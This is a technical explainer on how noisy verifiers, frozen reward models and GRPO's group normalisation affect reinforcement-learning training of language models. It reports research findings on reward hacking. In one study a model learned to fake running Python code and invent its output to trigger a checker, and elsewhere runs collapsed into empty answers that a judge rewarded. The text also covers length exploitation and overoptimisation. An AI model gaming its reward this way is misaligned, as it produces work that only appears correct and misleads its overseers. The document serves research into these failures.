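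Random flips are not quite zero-mean noise, because they can only lower a 1 and raise a 0. If the checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*,$$

where $r^*$ is the correct verdict and $\tilde r$ the one used in training. The constant $\rho^+$ drops out like any baseline. What remains is the clean expected gradient multiplied by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. Flipping 10% of verdicts leaves 80% of the gradient, flipping 30% leaves 40%, and at 50% nothing remains. Beyond that, training goes backwards.

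Moderate random noise in the reward can be almost harmless. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Clean rewards raised its accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped at random, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%. A systematic error did far more harm. Rewarding the right answer format, whether or not the answer was correct, gave only 26.0% and 22.5%, although the model learned to use the format 97% of the time.

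Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't cancel the factor $J$ exactly, although Hou gives this as part of the reason random flips do little harm. It would cancel $J$ if the noise rescaled every reward, but the noise rescales only the average, and each verdict is still 0 or 1. Take a question that the policy answers correctly 10% of the time. In a large group with clean rewards, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 3.3. With 10% of verdicts flipped, they differ by 2.1 on average. That is a 38% reduction, whereas $J$ alone would reduce the difference by 20%. Adam's rescaling and the averaging over many samples are more plausible explanations for why the flips do little harm.

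The pattern of the noise matters as well as the amount. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and drew new noise every time a problem came up. When they reversed all the test results for a whole group of responses at once, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 it reached without noise at flip rates up to 20%, lost 2 points at 30%, and lost much more at 40% and above. The margins of error are wide. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

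Finer noise did more damage at the same rate. The table gives the final reward on validation problems when the flip rate was 10%.

| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests, for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

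Several of these figures come from only one or two runs, so the order of the last two rows means little. But there is good reason to expect noise in single responses to be worse than noise that reverses whole groups. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses its advantages, so with flip rate $p$ the average advantage is $1 - 2p$ times the clean one, and a group of eight equally bad answers still produces no update. If pass/fail rewards are instead flipped independently at a rate of 10%, at least one of those eight answers receives a false reward 57% of the time. When only one does, its advantage is about 2.5.

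Other tests found larger losses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when training reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where $J$ is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested the effect of flipping verdicts on Python problems, with five runs for each setting. According to Gupta and Joshi, at $J = 0.3$ the models solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8% for clean training.

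The largest losses in the survey's list of random-noise tests, up to 30.7 points, come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which trained several small models for a fixed number of passes, with a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points in a short check, so some of the damage came from the set-up. Among other kinds of noise, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested one that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that uncorrected noise in that study also hurt abilities outside the training task, with one Llama model's score on a science test falling from 73.9 to 43.9.

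The good results should be treated with some caution, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in the survey use a Qwen model. One of those models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training on entirely random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The test may have been in the Qwen model's earlier training data. A Qwen model that does well despite noisy rewards may therefore owe some of its score to earlier training.

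### Fixed errors that the policy can find

A frozen reward model's errors are more like those of a checker that is wrong in the same way every time. A wrong answer key is one example, since the same wrong answer earns a reward whenever the question comes up. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) challenges the view that this kind of training tolerates noise well. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing correct answers with wrong ones taken from the model's own mistakes lowered average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The drop in accuracy grew steadily as more keys were wrong, with no collapse.

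In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show that a fixed error can do much more harm if the policy can learn to trigger it. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and built specific faults into the checker. Random flips mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English also mostly delayed it. At first this checker rejected almost everything, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

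The effect of wrong acceptances depended heavily on what triggered them. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. The model usually put the word in front of a mostly sound calculation. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write a program, pretend to run it and make up the output.

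Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, which they define as the average advantage, under correct scoring, of the responses that contain the trigger. If the trigger is common at the start and tends to occur in bad answers, rewarding it makes the policy worse and training collapses. If it tends to occur in good answers, the policy improves for a while and then stalls because almost every response earns the same full reward. A rare trigger that occurs in bad answers usually disappears.

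Such a collapse can look like a sudden instability even though the reward has favoured the same behaviour all along. The two-answer policy moved towards the higher-scoring answer about 25 times as fast when that answer had a probability of 50% as when it had a probability of 1%. An overrated kind of answer can likewise spread slowly at first and then quickly, with no change in the reward model.

The checker's error rate at the start does not predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. Training stalled below the result achieved with an error-free checker. They then halved the range by accepting near misses on only one side. The checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse, especially for the larger model, probably because the errors now pushed every estimate in the same direction.

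Chance can determine whether a policy finds a scoring error. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an AI judge gave the rewards and 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seed, so sampling noise determined which ones found the judge's error. Once a run had found it, the judge rewarded every answer that exploited it.

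## What does normalising scores within a group fix, and what does it break?

GRPO turns a group's scores into advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose a reward model multiplies all its scores for one prompt by a positive number $a$ and then adds $b$. If the original scores had mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the advantage of response $i$ is

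$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

the same as before. Normalisation therefore removes the prompt offset, and it also removes the excess scale that Niu and colleagues expect from reward model training. The cost is that a trivial difference between scores can look as large as an important one.

### Unbounded scores, bounded advantages

Suppose the standard deviation is the population version, which divides by the group size $G$. The advantages then sum to zero and their squares sum to $G$. If one advantage is $A$, the other $G-1$ must sum to $-A$, and their squares sum to at least $A^2/(G-1)$, which happens when they are all equal. So

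$$A^2 + \frac{A^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad |A| \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The limit is 1.73 for a group of 4, 2.65 for a group of 8 and 7.94 for a group of 64. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when calculating the standard deviation gives a slightly lower limit, and adding a small constant to the standard deviation lowers it further. Even if score gaps grew without limit during reward model training, GRPO's advantages would not exceed this limit.

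When all the responses in a group get similar rewards, the standard deviation approaches zero, but the differences between the rewards and their mean shrink with it, so the advantage stays bounded. Some accounts of GRPO's instability overlook this. In *REINFORCE++*, for example, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the near-zero standard deviation as "causing the advantage to explode".

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on grade-school mathematics and saw the size of the gradient vary from less than 0.01 to more than 5. They attribute the spikes to groups in which a response succeeds after a run of failures. A lone success gets the largest advantage possible in its group, but in a group of 8 that is only 2.65. The rest of a spike must come from the gradient of the log-probability, which the advantage multiplies, or from gradients from many groups pointing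 in the same direction.

### What an outlier still does

A bounded outlier can still spoil the rest of its group, as these groups of four show.

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |
| 1, 2, 3, 1000 | −0.580, −0.577, −0.575, 1.732 |

Raising the top score from 4 to 10 changes the sign of the advantage for the response scored 3. Training now makes that response less likely instead of more likely, although its score hasn't changed. If the 10 is a scoring error, training discourages what may be the best answer in the group. If the top score is 1000, the other three advantages are almost identical, so the update barely distinguishes a response scored 1 from one scored 3.

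Subtracting the mean causes the change of sign. Before the division, the four centred scores are already −3, −2, −1 and 6. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the outlier's influence, but it also shrinks the differences between the other responses' scores.

The mean acts as a baseline, so if outliers appear at random, the changes of sign add only noise over many groups, and the response scored 3 regains its positive advantage in groups without an outlier. The distortion from the division, however, persists over many groups. When the top score rose from 4 to 10, its lead over the mean quadrupled from 1.5 to 6, but its advantage rose by only about a quarter. An exceptional score always raises its own divisor, so averaging over more groups of the same size doesn't restore its full weight. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that GRPO's advantage is a biased estimate because the numerator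 and denominator depend on the same scores.

### Near ties and the "illusory advantage"

GRPO gives scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 exactly the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A difference of 0.001 may or may not be meaningful, depending on the reward model, but GRPO makes an equally large update either way.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an illusory advantage. They noticed it while training FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. For each prompt, the model produced 8 images from the same starting noise, and a reward model scored each image separately. Similar images got tightly clustered scores. As training went on, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. Training with the reward model HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours, and training with another, UnifiedReward, led to unnaturally dark images. HPSv2 also lowered the model's score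 on a test of how well images match their prompts, from 61.3 to 58.8, although UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6.

Their explanation starts from the formula for the advantage. Write $\Delta r_i$ for a score minus the group's mean and $\sigma_r$ for the group's standard deviation, so that $A_i = \Delta r_i/\sigma_r$. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, and treating $\sigma_r$ as a constant for the group, the gradient is

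$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{\Delta r_i}{\sigma_r}\,\nabla_\theta \rho_i\Big] = \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \Delta r_i\,\nabla_\theta \rho_i\Big],$$

where $\rho_i$ is the ratio between the current and old probabilities of response $i$. (For images, the formula also averages over the steps that generate the picture.) Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$. Nothing in the derivation depends on images, so the algebra is the same for text.

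The conclusion needs a qualification, because $\sigma_r$ is computed from the $\Delta r_i$. When the scores move closer together, both shrink, so the update stays about the same size but grows relative to the difference in scores that produced it.

Dividing scores by their group's standard deviation can amplify errors. Suppose the intended scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward model's scores then have a correlation of 0.995 with the intended ones. For a second prompt, the responses are nearly equal in quality, and their intended scores have a standard deviation of only 0.01. With errors of the same size, the correlation drops to 0.10. Without the division, the second prompt would affect the policy about a tenth as much as the first. Dividing makes their effects equal, even though the differences among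 the second prompt's scores are almost entirely error.

Normalisation also weakens the KL penalty when scores are nearly tied, because dividing the scores by a constant $\sigma_r$ has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma_r$. The effective penalty for the scores 0.700 to 0.703 is therefore one-thousandth as large as for the scores 1 to 4. A reward model that gives slightly higher scores to dark images can then move the policy a long way towards them.

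The experiments support the diagnosis less firmly than the algebra does. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons. This method uses a different reward model and still divides by the standard deviation, so comparing it with score-based training doesn't isolate the division's effect. Images that start from the same noise may also resemble one another more than sampled answers to an open question do.

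### When every response gets the same score

If all the scores in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the group produces no update. With a learned reward model this is rare, but an AI judge that rates answers in whole numbers often gives ties, and so does a pass/fail checker. A group helps train the policy only if it contains both passes and failures. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

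$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If the policy answers a question correctly half the time, 99% of groups of 8 answers are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect answers. The share is 57% at a success rate of 10% and 8% at a success rate of 1%. Increasing the group size to 64 raises that last figure to 47%. Only prompts with mixed groups are effective, so a batch can have far fewer effective prompts than total prompts, and their number shrinks as the policy learns to answer the easy questions consistently.

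The two-answer policy shows how dividing by the standard deviation affects mixed groups. Let A be the correct answer, with reward 1, and B the wrong one, with reward 0. If a share $q$ of the group is correct, the group's average update to the parameter $z$ equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, the standard deviation of its rewards. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the average update would be $q(1-q)$. A group of 8 with four correct answers therefore gives an update of 0.50 with the division and 0.25 without it. With only one correct answer, the figures are 0.33 and 0.11. The division gives rare successes more weight, which helps on hard questions if the checker is right.

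*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves this link between disagreement and update size for pass/fail rewards, and uses it to relate three training methods. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where the standard deviation is zero. Discarding these groups frees space in the batch, but the policy learns nothing about the questions it always gets wrong.

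### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still provide little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy from reward variance. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, whatever the size of the gap between their scores. Reward variance is the variance of its scores across the responses that the current policy samples for a prompt, and it can be high even when the order is wrong.

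Their first theorem concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by an amount $\gamma$. That reward can be the reward model's score or the true reward. For a starting policy $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ and scores between $-1$ and $1$,

$$t_\gamma = \Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\big]^{-1/3}\Big).$$

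The symbol $\Omega$ means that the time is at least a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. If the average variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The constant depends on $\gamma$, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters.

The theorem applies to policies that generate tokens through a softmax, as language models do, and assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The earlier paper on vanishing gradients showed that low variance makes the gradient small at a given moment, but the gradient could still have grown quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher-order derivatives are also small, so the training objective is flat around the starting policy as well as at it.

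A second theorem considers accuracy, assuming a simpler policy in which every complete response has its own parameter. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by $\gamma$. With another reward model that is almost completely inaccurate, training takes a time at most proportional to $1/\pi_{\theta(0)}(y^\gamma \mid x)$, where $y^\gamma$ is some response whose true reward is more than $\gamma$ above the starting average. The accurate model ranks all the responses correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the ones the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate model scores a single good response far above all the others and gets most of the remaining order wrong.

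This proves that such reward models exist but doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues note that at almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others. Accuracy also protects against reward hacking later on. In best-of-N sampling, which only picks the highest-scoring of several answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which answer is picked.

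To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy's own answers. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed its scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance. The table leaves out two of the intermediate mixtures.

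| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy-gradient method was RLOO, which uses the average score of the other sampled responses as a baseline and doesn't divide by their standard deviation. The compressed reward raised ArmoRM's score much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score more than ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, ArmoRM's score levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and in some cases could fall.

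After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in ArmoRM's score. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the gain in ArmoRM's score. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation is not a general finding. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the gain in ArmoRM's score, with a correlation of 0.94.

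A further experiment used four public reward models with several starting policies. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on RewardBench, produced the highest variance for every policy. It also produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest gains in the true reward. The best reward model depended on the starting policy, so a ranking that ignores the policy can't identify the best one for a given training run.

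### Why dividing by the standard deviation is no cure

Razin and colleagues considered multiplying all the scores by a constant to offset the small updates that come with low variance, but in preliminary tests this did not change the trends. When the expected gradient is tiny, sampling noise can dominate an estimate of it, and multiplying the scores enlarges the gradient and the noise by the same factor.

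GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges advantages more in some groups than in others, which can give random scoring errors too much weight. Suppose a policy gives a good answer 1% of the time. The reward model scores that answer 2 points above the rest, and the other answers differ only by random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 12 in every 13 groups of 8 answers contain no good answer. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the squared advantages in such a group would sum to about 0.018, compared with 3.5 in a group with one good answer. After the division, the sum is 8 in both, so each of the 12 groups that contain only scoring error gets as much weight as the one that contains the useful signal.

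With an error-free pass/fail checker, the answers within each of those 12 groups would tie exactly, so the groups would contribute no training signal. The same division that gives useful weight to a rare success therefore amplifies noise when a learned reward model supplies the scores. The extra updates cancel over many groups if the model's errors are random, but not if they all favour, say, longer answers.

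Sampling more responses per prompt would help with the shortage of good answers, because more groups would contain one. Razin and colleagues also suggest training reward models to leave wider margins between responses, though they consider how best to raise reward variance an open question.

### Dropping or sharing the divisor

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions, because nearly all their rewards are the same and so the standard deviation is small. They call this a difficulty bias. Whether it is a fault depends on the aim, since the extra weight speeds up learning on hard questions but means that training no longer maximises the average success rate.

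Their method, Dr. GRPO, also removes the term in GRPO that divides each response's loss by its length. That term penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, so it encourages the model to make wrong answers longer. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, while maintaining accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both terms, and the length term directly explains the change in length, these results provide little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

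The rewards in that experiment were all 0 or 1, so removing the divisor couldn't let any response dominate. A learned reward model's scores have no such limits. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10, Dr. GRPO gives the top response an advantage of 6, and a prompt whose scores spread ten times as widely gets advantages ten times as large. Removing the divisor therefore keeps near ties harmless but brings back the scale problem.

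REINFORCE++ instead computes the standard deviation over the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. Hu and colleagues describe two versions. The basic version subtracts the batch mean and can work with a single response per prompt. The other samples several responses per prompt and subtracts each group's mean before dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

The basic version doesn't remove prompt offsets, and neither does a single shift for the whole reward model. In the earlier example, one prompt had scores of 5.1 and 4.9 and the other had −2.9 and −3.1. The basic version gives advantages of 1.02 and 0.97 for the first prompt and −0.97 and −1.02 for the second, whereas the version with group means gives 1 and −1 for each.

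That second version also keeps advantages small when scores are nearly tied. If a batch contains the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 for one prompt and 0.700 to 0.703 for another, the largest advantages are about 1.90 for the first prompt and 0.002 for the second. The order of the steps matters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first released in 2024, describes a form of two-step normalisation that uses the group's mean and standard deviation first and the batch's afterwards. The first step enlarges a near tie until it looks like a clear difference, and the second step then scales both alike.

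A shared divisor gives weaker protection against outliers. In a batch of 1,024, the limit on an advantage is about 32. If one response scores 20 above the mean and the other scores have a standard deviation of 1, its advantage is about 17, compared with a maximum of 1.73 in a GRPO group of 4. The outlier compresses the differences within other groups only slightly, but its own effect on the update is far larger.

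Hu and colleagues' results mostly favour the shared divisor, by varying amounts. With a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 comparisons, the basic version scored 46.7 on a chat test using one response per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 using four. GRPO's reward rose faster, but its policy also moved away from the reference model faster, which they interpret as reward hacking. Larger steps on near ties would produce the same pattern.

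The gap was wider on logic puzzles, where REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7. On mathematics with a Python tool, the version of REINFORCE++ that uses group means reached 24.1, against 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO, but it also used a different estimate of the KL penalty. In a deliberately extreme test, models were trained with each method on just 30 competition problems. The GRPO model solved 95% of them and none of the next year's problems on a first attempt, while the REINFORCE++ model solved 71% and 2.5%. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a study that used 16,000 GPU hours, as finding that normalising over the batch works slightly better than normalising by prompt.

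### Adding noise on purpose

Wei and colleagues take the opposite approach to tied groups with ReDit (reward dithering), which adds a small random number with mean zero to each reward before GRPO normalises the group. The rewards come from rules, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Because the noise makes identical rewards differ, a tied group still produces an update.

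After 9,000 training steps, GRPO with this noise reached 90.8% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 89.1% without it. On harder competition mathematics the figures were 52.6% and 48.0%, and on geometry problems with diagrams 44.7% and 43.1%. Wei and colleagues report that the noisy version passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 1,000 steps. Random rewards alone can improve Qwen models, so they also tested Llama and Mistral models and found gains in those as well.

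They attribute the gains to exploration, since the noise keeps the policy moving where the rewards are flat and may lead it to better responses. They prove that the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but only for the objective without group normalisation. When every response in a group has the same reward, this also holds with normalisation, because each response is equally likely to draw the highest noise value. The update is then a random step that averages zero.

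Wei and colleagues argue less convincingly that the noise can speed up training. They infer this by adding the variance of the noise to the reward variance in a theorem by Razin and colleagues. But the theorem assumes exact gradients, which the noise doesn't change, so the noise can't reduce the minimum training time that the theorem gives. Even a lower minimum wouldn't prove that training finishes sooner. Any benefit must come from the randomness of the steps.

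Wei and colleagues also tested other noise levels. Noise a fifth as large helped little, and noise ten times as large made the results worse. Random steps in tied groups can't explain why one small level worked better than another, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noise in those groups, which makes the advantages the same size at every level. Small noise also barely affects mixed groups, where the real rewards differ by much more. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its steps in tied groups are tiny, yet adding the noise gave about the same gain, raising its score on grade-school mathematics from 86.1% to 87.7%. The improvement may be real, but its cause is unclear.

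Dithering can help even though scoring errors do harm, because the noise it adds is much milder. Wei and colleagues draw new noise for each response, so the policy can't learn to exploit it. A flipped verdict reverses the gap between a right and a wrong answer, but this noise is too small to change which answer counts as correct. A gap of 1 is about 24 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two answers' noise values.

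When Wei and colleagues replaced the pass/fail rewards with a reward model's continuous scores between 0 and 1, the added noise made no discernible difference to speed or final accuracy. Continuous scores rarely tie, so GRPO was already updating on almost every group.

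## Does it matter that the reward model is frozen?

Normalisation changes how strongly scores affect the policy, but it does not change the reward model. The policy keeps changing during training, so a reward model that scored a run's first answers accurately may be badly wrong about later ones.

### How a fixed scorer goes wrong

Suppose the true quality of an answer depends only on its length $\ell$, in hundreds of words, and equals $4\ell - \ell^2$. The best length is then 200 words. Developers collect comparisons between answers of 50 to 150 words and fit a reward model that can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward rises by about 2 points for every additional 100 words.

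| Length in words | True score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 4 | 5 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 0 | 9 |

The reward model scores the answers it was trained on nearly correctly. Training lengthens the language model's answers because longer ones score higher, and beyond 200 words every update makes them worse. Gradient variance doesn't cause this. With exact gradients, the reward would climb smoothly from 3 to 9 while the true score fell to 0.

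Selecting high-scoring answers favors those that the reward model overrates, even when the answers resemble the training data. If scoring errors vary as much as true quality does, the top-scoring answer's lead over the average is about twice its true lead in quality. A frozen reward model overrates the same answers at every update, so these errors accumulate in the policy.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that unlimited data doesn't solve the problem. With more comparisons, the reward model converges on the best fit for the original policy's answers, which is generally not the best fit for the current policy's. In the example, a million comparisons of short answers would still give a slope of 2. This applies when the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. If it could,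 it would eventually fit both policies' answers.

A run's stability is therefore poor evidence of its quality. Lambert and Calandra argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that searching for "stable" runs with rising reward makes a mismatch between reward and quality more likely. Their position paper doesn't measure the effect, but such a search would easily select the run in the length example.

### The 2022 scaling law

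Asking people to judge the policy throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

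The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early rise and $\beta$ the later decline. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n sampling and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gains peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

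Random scoring error can't explain the decline on its own. If the errors are independent of the true score and both are normally distributed, the true score still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy leaving the range of the proxy's training data, as in the length example. They also warn that the law may break down for policies that can actively manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

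Overoptimisation can happen without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the result suggests that training on a fixed set of comparisons can itself cause overoptimisation.

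### How much drift can the data support?

The 2022 study found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each possible response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can raise the average true score by more than

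$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The best of $N$ independent normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. $M$ comparisons cover at most 2$M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and give no information about any others. At best, then, the policy can choose the best of those relevant responses. The limit on $K$ gives the same early rise with $\sqrt{K}$ that Gao and colleagues observed.

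If this is right, the useful amount of drift grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons would support a KL divergence 2.3 higher. The theorem explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected true score, so optimising further against it does not lower the true score on average.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach by selecting from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve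 when the labels were noisy.

So the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts.

### What a KL penalty cannot correct

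The KL penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a heavier penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of score against distance. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

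In the length example, the right penalty would stop the policy at 200 words. But the reward model's scores rise at the same rate on both sides of 200 words, so developers need an outside measure of quality to find the right penalty. The penalty also doesn't correct the reward model's errors about answers that the initial policy already gives.

Some exploits also require only a small KL divergence. Suppose the reward model overrates a phrase that appears in one answer in 1,000. A policy that always uses the phrase, but otherwise answers as before, has a KL divergence of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9. A KL penalty loose enough to allow substantial improvement may therefore also allow the exploit. Harmless changes in wording add to the penalty too.

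### New comparisons on the current policy's answers

The most direct remedy is to let people compare the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that $k$ successive reward models each cover a distance $d/k$ with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The final gain is then

$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than one reward model gives over the same distance. Under these assumptions, four reward models could achieve four times the peak gain of one, because each stage could stop at its own peak. Gao and colleagues expected this to fail for large $k$.

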